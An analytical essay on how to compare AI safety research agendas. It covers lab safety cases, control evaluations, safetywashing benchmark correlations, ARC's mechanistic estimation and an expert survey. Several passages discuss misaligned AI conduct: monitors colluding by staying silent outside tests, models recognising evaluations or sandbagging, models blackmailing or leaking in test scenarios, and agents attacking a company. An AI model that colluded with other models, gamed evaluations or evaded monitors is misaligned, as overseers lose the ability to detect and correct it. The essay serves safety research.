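Researchers can ignore a plan more easily than a rule that stops their company from continuing until they have an answer. Such a rule usually requires a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

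In the same year Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers could not rule out that it was dangerous or deliberately underperforming in tests. Hobbhahn praised these sketches and wanted more like them. By 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic had also promised in its policy to make "an affirmative case" about misalignment for sufficiently advanced systems. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

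**OpenAI.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller experiments to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

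The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover training by reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. Several of them raise research problems. Under them, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this recognition passes a set threshold. This requires a reliable measure of recognition and a reason for choosing the threshold. Developers should also run a monitor that catches nearly all misaligned actions, and measuring how many it catches requires a realistic collection of such actions.

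By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and before its public release. It admitted that these requirements slowed its releases.

Two weeks later OpenAI proposed extending the idea across the industry. As InfoCom reports, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed level of capability, and the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model. If other companies agreed, they would all depend on monitoring research to proceed to their next models. But OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits. It also wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist concedes is hard to compare between laboratories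 and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped a pledge to stop training if safety fell too far behind. It added a requirement to maintain a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic wanted the goals to be ambitious but achievable, and hoped that publishing them would force its departments to work together.

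Anthropic must have a roadmap but can change what is on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that this was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and that everything depended on trusting the company.

One of Anthropic's original goals was to automate the search for holes in the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Previous goals*, the system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such holes. Anthropic finished three months early. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filter. These are Anthropic's own figures, but it had at least set the test in advance.

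The alignment goal was vaguer. Anthropic would check a sample of its training data against the document that describes how its model Claude should behave, try to break its own arguments that Claude is aligned, and use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It never said how much signal would be meaningful. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. The data check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and attempts to break the alignment arguments had been less extensive than intended. The company said that all its recent reports on new models included interpretability evidence, but it did not say whether that evidence had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed.

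Anthropic's roadmap now has dated goals for security, investigating misuse, monitoring the company's own AI development, and policy, but none for alignment. Anthropic wants more time to decide which alignment goals would be effective, so researchers looking for an alignment problem to work on will find very little in the roadmap.

Anthropic's public list probably understates its safety work and doesn't show that the company has lost interest. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, a report on an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

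Mowshowitz's more basic criticism, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Amodei asserts with little argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Better security and monitoring are sensible priorities if that is true, but otherwise Anthropic could meet every goal on its roadmap and still not have solved the hard part of alignment.

### From a claim to a research problem

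Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer might make about misalignment, and each has a different gap:

- The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. This may soon stop being true.
- If the system tried to cause harm, people would notice and stop it. The monitors might be misaligned too, and keep quiet.
- Training gave the system the intended goal. Nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet.
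- Its developers understand the system well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. They are far from being able to do this.

Suppose a company wants to let a model write software for its own staff and uses the second argument, claiming that its monitoring would stop at least 99 per cent of the model's attempts to do harm. To support this claim, it runs a control evaluation, in which a team instructs or retrains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous action and counts how many attempts get through.

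If the monitoring stops all 300 attempts, the company has reasonable statistical support for claiming that it stops at least 99 per cent of such attempts, because a system that stopped fewer would get a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This holds only if the attempts resemble those a misaligned model would make.

Now suppose the company's monitor stops only 95 per cent. The company adds a second one, which also stops 95 per cent when tested alone. If their failures were independent, 0.25 per cent of attempts (0.05 × 0.05) would escape both. But the two monitors may miss the same things, which is the possibility Hobbhahn asks about. If the second stops only half of what the first misses, 2.5 per cent escape and the claim is false. To reach 99 per cent, the second has to stop at least four-fifths of what the first misses. A thousand attempts would produce about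 50 misses on which to test it.

Collusion is harder to rule out, even with a perfect score, because a misaligned monitor might report everything during the evaluation and stay silent later. The company lacks a way to find out how a monitor would behave when it believed that the stakes were real. A research team could start by secretly training some monitors to stay silent on certain occasions and asking a second team to identify them. If the second team usually succeeded, the company would have some evidence for its claim, although a monitor that became misaligned by accident might be harder to spot than one deliberately trained to stay silent. If the second team usually failed, the company would need a different argument or would have to keep the model away from work where it could do harm.

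This makes a safety case a good source of research problems, because anyone can see which claim a result would support. But it has the same limit as Christiano's method of looking for counterexamples, because a gap in the argument goes unnoticed unless somebody thinks of it. A company with a deadline also has a reason to choose the argument that needs the least new research, which is unlikely to be the one based on understanding the system.

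| Plan | Main assumption | Research tasks | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | AGI by about 2027, with no breakthroughs and no government action | Monitoring, control, tests for scheming, security | Models' reasoning becomes unreadable |
| Clymer, January 2025 | A responsible company has to keep up with its rivals for now | Security, preparing to use AI for safety research | AI begins to speed up AI development substantially |
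| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Capabilities grow without large jumps | Amplified oversight, robust training, monitoring, interpretability | A jump out of proportion to the inputs |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The United States and China can make a deal that each can verify | Verification technology, control, then fundamental work on alignment | The deal fails, or more chips are hidden than expected |
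| Anthropic, October 2026 | Competent work and caution can keep the risks very small | Security, automated investigations, internal monitoring; no dated alignment goal | The company decides that other goals would be more effective |
| OpenAI, September to December 2026 | Developers can gather enough evidence during training to justify continuing | Measuring test recognition, better monitors, containment | Experience with its own training runs, or less ability to monitor models |

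## By what criteria can a research agenda be judged?

Each of these plans leads to different research, and a funder or student who doesn't know which plan is right still has to compare agendas. Many people in effective altruism start with three factors: how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. A numerical version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It calls the first two factors scale and solvability. *Against neglectedness* writes all three out as ratios:

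- Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent added to the resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra dollar adds to the resources.

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a funder has $2 million for one of two imaginary problems, X and Y.

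| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if solved | 4 points | 1 point |
| Current budget | $20 million | $2 million |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the budget | 10% | 20% |
| What an extra $2 million adds to the budget | 10% | 100% |
| Share solved by the extra $2 million | 1% | 20% |
| Cut in risk from the extra $2 million | 0.04 points | 0.2 points |

Problem X is four times as important, but on these figures the money does five times as much good in Y.

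The table uses a linear approximation, so a tenth of a doubling solves a tenth of what a full doubling would. But early money usually achieves more than later money. If every doubling solved the same share of X, the extra $2 million would be worth log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 of a doubling and would cut the risk by about 0.055 points, which would still leave Y well ahead.

Mistakes in the inputs matter more. Suppose companies already spend $8 million a year on Y under another name, and the funder doesn't know. Y's real budget is then $10 million, so the extra $2 million adds only 20 per cent and cuts the risk by 0.04 points, the same as in X. The two would also tie if doubling X's budget solved 50 per cent of the problem instead of 10. Nobody could rule that out from experience, because nobody has doubled an alignment budget and measured how much of the problem that solved. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours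 prioritises the world's problems* gives a range of 10 to 100 per cent for problems where progress is easy and about 1 per cent where it is slow.

In practice the inputs are people's guesses. The AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas for how much they help to prevent an existential catastrophe and called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave interpretability 8 out of 10 and agent foundations 3, though he thought people learned more from agent foundations. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series co-written by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, gives each area up to three dots per factor. Honesty, moral decision-making, resistance to adversarial attacks and getting AI to avoid seeking power all receive three dots for importance, so that factor can't be used to rank them against each other.

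A field's neglectedness also changes while people train to work in it. Critch scored interpretability 8 out of 10 for neglect in 2015 and 6 in 2020, and expected the score to fall to 2 by 2030. A student who picked it in 2020 because few people worked on it would have finished a doctorate in a much more crowded field.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. An area can be neglected because nobody has thought of it, which is a good reason to enter, or because capable people tried it and left. It is also easy to count neglectedness twice, because someone who knows only that an area is neglected may guess that easy discoveries remain there and score it highly for tractability too.

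Another problem is that a partial solution may be worth nothing. If Soares is right about the hard part, solving 10 per cent of it does not remove 10 per cent of the danger. The funder can instead read the figure as a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem. The average is the same, but the money then has a 90 per cent chance of buying no safety. The formula is more useful for identifying which number a disagreement depends on than for producing a ranking.

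### Would success help, and would it last?

The importance figure holds only if success would reduce the risk, so it depends on the theory of change. The simplest way to check that theory is to write out its steps and look for the weakest. The lie-detecting probe has to work on current models and keep working on later ones, and a company has to use it and hold back a model that fails. If each of these four steps has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four succeed is 24 per cent. If the chance that a company would hold a model back is only 10 per cent, the total falls to about 3 per cent, and a more accurate probe would barely raise it.

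Some theories of change don't require a company to use the technique. Critch values some research because it shows that AI companies could meet a public demand. A company can more easily dismiss a demand for fair or accountable systems if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they already exist. Such research could help even if its first version were never used, but only if somebody with power makes the demand.

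Christiano has a stricter standard for the methods themselves. He looks for alignment techniques that are secure, competitive and scalable:

- A *secure* method works even if circumstances conspire against it, which takes an argument and not only a run of successful tests.
- A *competitive* method costs little enough that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. He would count it a success if the share of resources spent on alignment shrank towards zero as systems became more powerful.
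- A *scalable* method keeps working when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

One criterion is whether an approach will keep working as AI systems become more capable, and it rules out many approaches. A reward function that roughly approximates what people want may work for a weak system, but a stronger one will exploit the errors in the approximation. A fixed, hand-written reward function therefore fails this criterion, even if it works well today.

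Christiano is this demanding because it is easy to look at an uncertain future and decide that a method will probably be fine. He also finds it much easier to judge whether a method is competitive than how uncompetitive it is. He accepts that his three conditions may be impossible to meet, but thinks people would learn something useful from finding out exactly why. The drawback is that very few agendas pass. Most of the methods in Hobbhahn's two-to-three-year plan would fail these conditions, though Hobbhahn would say that a method only needs to last until something better replaces it.

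### Capability externalities

Safety research can also make AI more powerful, a side effect called a capability externality. Hendrycks therefore prefers research on honesty to research on truthfulness. An honest model reports what it believes, while a truthful one must also be right, and the rest of the AI industry already works on making models right more often. He thinks even honesty research carries some risk, because a good lie detector might uncover knowledge in a model that developers could then use.

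In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, Hendrycks among them, replaced this sort of argument with a measurement. They took 26 chat models and twelve ordinary capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and gave model *i* a single capability score:

*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on test *j*. The weights *w*ⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. The researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

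| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering long-document questions (used in scalable oversight research) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating demographic groups alike | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
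| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows measured hardly anything separate from capability. About half of the safety benchmarks were like this. Such benchmarks make it easy to present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*.

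The choice of formula alone can cause the problem. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score (lower is better). This score adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 95 per cent of the time but always claims 85 per cent confidence. It gets a much better score, 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06, despite its worse calibration. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

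These results are now dated, since they cover open models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 70B. One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, objected at the time that the results described past AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation by itself. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation in the bottom row of the table could change sign. adamk agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not last, but considered them a practical first step towards finding out which problems will persist as models grow.

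The correlation that the study measures is also slightly different from an externality. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better on safety, whereas an externality means that safety work makes models more capable. The two are related, because people competing on a benchmark that correlates with capability will be tempted to raise their scores by building more capable models. But a technique could make a given model more truthful without making it better at mathematics.

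adamk and colleagues want safety researchers to leave highly correlated properties to capability researchers, since ordinary progress will improve them anyway. This is really an argument about neglectedness, and it says nothing about whether the improvement will be large or fast enough. Suppose a model misleads its users in 1 per cent of tasks and its more capable successor does so in 0.1 per cent. If the first does a thousand unsupervised tasks and people trust the second with a hundred thousand, the number of misleading results rises from 10 to 100. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports roughly this situation: models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. As the title admits, the graphs represent its author's intuitions and not measurements.

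A correlated property can also matter in cases a benchmark leaves out. Scores on a test of everyday honesty may improve with every new model while honesty under strong temptation does not. adamk and colleagues accept that a benchmark may miss the property people care about, and they exempt "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold and are not meant as targets.

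Ren and colleagues also used their results to argue against top-down planning. They found that some tests of resistance to adversarial inputs correlated closely with capability while others did not, even though researchers had justified both with similar arguments. They concluded that intuitive arguments from alignment theory are a poor guide to priorities. The evidence supports this conclusion for claims about existing models, but it cannot settle a claim like Soares's, which is about systems outside the sample.

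Newer studies suggest that "safety" may be several quantities rather than one that either follows capability or doesn't. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' tendency to avoid dangerous actions and their Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between two models' answers. It used these ratings to measure general quality, whereas Ren and colleagues had classed them as an alignment benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

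Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from one widely used test of social bias, the accuracy version of BBQ, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This version of BBQ is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

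The answer can even depend on how researchers score a single benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Scores that give credit for spotting unsafe records rose with models' general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71 on one such measure), while the share of harmless records that models correctly passed was almost unrelated to it (0.16). The benchmark's main score was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 and beaten five of the 21 models. It is therefore worth asking which measurement supports a claim that an area of safety research has no capability externalities.

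### What counts as progress?

A funder who has already backed an agenda also has to decide whether it is making progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He includes mathematics in this second category because people can check proofs reliably. Conceptual research has no experiment or proof to rely on, so people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it.

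R-Judge shows a weakness of "number-go-up" research, which is judged by a score. Somebody can improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure, though other people can usually discover this by trying a different metric. Normal science takes longer to judge, but Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of doing so, and he puts much of alignment research in this category.

Conceptual work is the hardest to judge because a mistake in an argument can go unnoticed indefinitely if every reader makes it too. Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Disagreement is also weak evidence that an argument is wrong. When Soares failed to convince Ngo of the sharp left turn, the argument may have been weak or Ngo may have missed the point, and they could not run an experiment to find out which.

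People who can't judge a piece of work directly often judge where it came from, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. This works well for a chemist whose past results other laboratories have reproduced. But a conceptual researcher's record may consist of earlier conceptual work that was just as hard to judge, so a funder may end up relying on reputation.

Most agendas contain more than one kind of research. Researchers can measure the accuracy of a lie-detecting probe and test whether it carries over from geography to medicine. Whether either result is evidence about a system that is deliberately hiding its aims is largely a conceptual question, and the agenda's theory of change depends on the answer. It is an encouraging sign when conceptual research starts to produce questions that other people can settle by proof or experiment.

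### The Alignment Research Center

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one ARC researcher's personal account of the organisation's agenda. The agenda aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure rare disasters. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a company would need about three million uses without a failure, and a deceptive model could still pass every test. ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, which are based on the network's internal workings and do not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour will resemble what people have seen.

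The post illustrates the difference with a problem about numbers. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, for a total of 40. An estimate from sampling would be 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04, assuming the remaining numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate starts from zero, because there is no evident reason for either score to be more common. It still treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero after the check, so the estimate moves only to 40 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

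The starting assumption could be wrong. ARC is betting that whenever such an estimate fails, it fails because of some structure that a person could point out and build into a better estimate. In its Matching Sampling Principle, ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For one simple type, the multilayer perceptron, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. The method calculates the statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before.

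But random networks have learned nothing, and trained ones are what matter. The rest of the pipeline is much less developed:

- ARC has to find the structure that training adds to a network and use it to improve the estimates. The post calls many of its ideas here "half-baked" and says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.
- The method has to cope with the questions that people really put to a model. ARC has spent very little time on this, though it has recently turned it into a set of definite technical problems.
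- Somebody has to say in mathematical terms which outcomes are good. The post's author considers this the most neglected part, and expects that ARC will be unable to test any answer for years.
- ARC would also like to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. This part is optional, and nobody has yet stated it as a precise conjecture.

ARC plans to watch the network during training because inspecting it afterward may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. A trained network could be unreadable in the same way.

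The author says that solving good toy examples of the structure problem would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". This is useful to a funder because the author has specified in advance what would count against the agenda, although without setting a date.

### Evaluations for deceptive behaviour

Other researchers study deception by putting a model in a situation where misleading people would help it, and recording its behavior. This work can start immediately on existing models, and it seems to address a problem that greater capability does not remove. When Wang and colleagues compared 21 models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). This is weak evidence because the comparison was exploratory and the sample was small. In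 the same study, a strong trade-off between two other safety scores appeared with seven models but disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

Hendrycks lists several criticisms of research on honesty that apply here too. Researchers often use contrived situations and push models into lying, which may reveal little about lies told under realistic conditions. A future model that understands its own situation might also get around the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical methods can catch a model that underperforms on purpose in a naive way, but they do not claim to catch one that does it cleverly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports no very significant scheming in current models, but warns that if it appeared, even measuring alignment would be hard, because models are already quite aware of their situation.

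| Criterion | ARC's agenda | Evaluations for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Very high if the whole pipeline works | High if companies act on bad results |
| Tractability | Good on random networks, unknown beyond them | Good on current models |
| Neglectedness | Few people know the methods | Companies and public institutes already do it |
| Theory of change | Explicit, but needs several unsolved steps | Short, but depends on what a company does next |
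| More capable systems | Designed to keep working | Weaker if models recognise tests |
| Capability externalities | Probably small so far | Probably small |
| Evidence of progress | Mathematics for one step, argument for the rest | Experiments now, argument about future systems |

The two agendas have almost opposite strengths, partly because the criteria conflict. Researchers get quick feedback by studying existing systems, but the scalability criterion concerns systems that don't exist yet. An agenda that is hard to evaluate also tends to stay neglected, so the formula can give it a high score because of the same difficulty that makes its tractability impossible to estimate.

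Competitiveness can conflict with avoiding externalities. A technique that makes products better will spread on its own, but it may also speed up AI development. Making AI less inclined to seek power should add nothing to its capabilities, and Hendrycks expects it to reduce them a little, so he doubts that any military would want such AI without an international agreement.

People also disagree about whether scalability should be a requirement or one consideration among several. If it is a requirement, evaluations for deception fail it unless someone finds a way to stop models recognising them. If it is one consideration, a funder can lower the estimated value of these evaluations to reflect the chance that they stop working. Suppose good evaluations would cut the risk by 2 percentage points if they still worked on the first really dangerous systems, that there is a 30 per cent chance they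 would, and that $2 million has a 50 per cent chance of producing them. The expected reduction in risk is then 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. Suppose also that ARC's pipeline would cut the risk by 10 points if it succeeded. The same $2 million would do more good at ARC if it raised the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points. Neither the post nor Wentworth's test of whether a sub-problem blocks many different plans can show whether the increase would be 1 point or 5, so a funder has to rely on the judgement of people who know the work.

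## Do experts and funders agree on priorities?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led a survey of experts on 105 technical research areas. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first to rank a comprehensive list of such areas. They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on important papers in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

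Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on those problems.

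O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they call *promise*, which can be at most 25.

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
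| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and theories of how neural networks learn ranked last. The respondents were also fairly optimistic, as all but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

The 53 people made 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one of the questions. These include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of how well AI can automate AI research.

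Nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and the development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
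| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing (isolating sensitive computation) | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original problem | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Six of the nine are security engineering, which O'Brien and colleagues think needs larger programmes lasting two to five years. Oddly, the third row is also 12th on their list of the most promising areas. They say an area must average at least 4 on both questions to make that list, but the list is the 15 areas with the highest product of the two scores, and two of them average below 4 on tractability.

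O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much respondents agreed by averaging the variance of the two sets of ratings. A variance of 2.80 means ratings typically lay about 1.7 points from the average, which is a lot on a five-point scale, while a variance of 0.29 means they lay about half a point from it.

| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Building AI systems that people can formally verify | 2.80 |
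| Security where many AI agents interact | 0.34 | Analysing features and circuits inside networks | 2.56 |
| Checking that interpretability methods work | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Methods and metrics for evaluation | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Monitoring language-model agents | 0.47 | Making hardware tamper-proof or tamper-evident | 1.95 |

### How firm is the ranking?

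A one-point change in one person's rating could change the order at the top. Only three people rated the importance of the first-placed area. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have been (14 ÷ 3) × 4.25 ≈ 19.83 and it would have come third. If two had, it would have come sixth. The second-placed area would have dropped to fifth if one person had rated its importance a point lower.

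The scores for monitoring language-model agents are on firmer ground, with nine ratings on each question. The published variances give standard errors of √(0.50 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.24 for importance and √(0.44 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.22 for tractability, and about 1.4 for their product. A 95 per cent range for the area's promise would then run from roughly 17 to 22.5, which includes the scores of all the top 16. Even this range assumes that the people who replied resemble the experts who didn't.

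The difference between the top and bottom of the survey's ranking is much more reliable than the differences among the top ten areas. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, which scored 18.59 with a standard error of about 0.8. Ten people rated reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI system grades another's answers, and it scored 8.68. A funder can conclude that experts preferred the first area to the second, but not which of the top ten is best.

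Since people rated only the categories they knew, a difference in scores between two areas may really be a difference between the people who rated them. The modest scores for theory are more telling because people might be expected to favour their own field. Eleven people rated *embedded agency*, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their average scores were 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, and it came 59th out of 76.

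O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of two years and $10 million puts slow research at a disadvantage. In 2021, for example, Wentworth privately expected his theory of abstraction to take about eight years to become useful in practice. Someone who agreed with him would still have to rate the theory low on tractability.

But the time limit applies only to tractability. If embedded agency had scored 4.25 on that question, like the top-ranked area, its promise score would have risen from 10.96 to about 15.1, and it would have ranked 28th. Its score for importance, a question with no deadline, would still hold it back. The definition of severe harm may matter more for that score. A cyberattack by ordinary criminals could cause $10 billion of damage, and a theory of agency would do little to prevent it. Researchers who study agency because they fear human extinction are working on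 a different problem from the one in the survey.

The survey also leaves out neglectedness, which is usually weighed alongside importance and tractability. The tractability question partly makes up for this, because $10 million achieves less in a crowded field and a well-informed respondent would allow for that. But O'Brien and colleagues did not ask what others were already spending. They still conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance, although they report that companies, non-profits and government institutes already run such tests. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent, but this doesn't show that the area is more neglected than others.

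The scores also don't fully support some of their advice. They recommend that funders support tools for scalable oversight, citing high promise and strong consensus. Research on monitoring agents fits that description, but the five areas they classify under scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems, rank between 32nd and 69th.

One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more capable AI, and that this could cancel out the benefit to safety. The area's score does not include this risk.

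### What splits the experts

Longer interviews from about a year earlier give some of the reasons why people were unimpressed enough to give a rating of 3. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how human-level AI would arrive, what could go wrong and what to do about it. The interviews predate reasoning models, so they are best read as a record of earlier views.

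| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be roughly a scaled-up language model | 7 | 4 |
| The likely disaster is a takeover by misaligned AI | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

The rows do not add up to 17 because McLean counted only the people who brought a subject up.

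The disagreement in the first row affects almost every technical agenda, because experiments on language models may be worth much less if something very different replaces them. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, recalled that when AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game of Go, was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected general intelligence to look like it. He suspected they were making the same mistake with language models. Two of the seven people on the other side replied that researchers should concentrate on language models however likely they are to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. This means deliberately choosing a subject because it can be studied, which is reasonable if researchers have no way to make progress on the alternatives.

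Experts who agreed about the danger could still want different research. Evan Hubinger thought that only interpretability could give researchers any confidence that a model wasn't deceptive, since they don't know whether a given change in training makes deception more or less likely. Ajeya Cotra preferred testing models from the outside, which she thought might provide "85% of what we need". She thought interpretability might provide all of it, but had made too little progress for the time available. They disagreed more about tractability and timelines than about the value of success.

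The survey shows some sign of the same dispute. Analysing features and circuits, the core of reverse-engineering a network, ranked 60th, and raters disagreed about it more than about almost anything else. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, with strong agreement among raters. This makes sense, because both sides would find the check useful.

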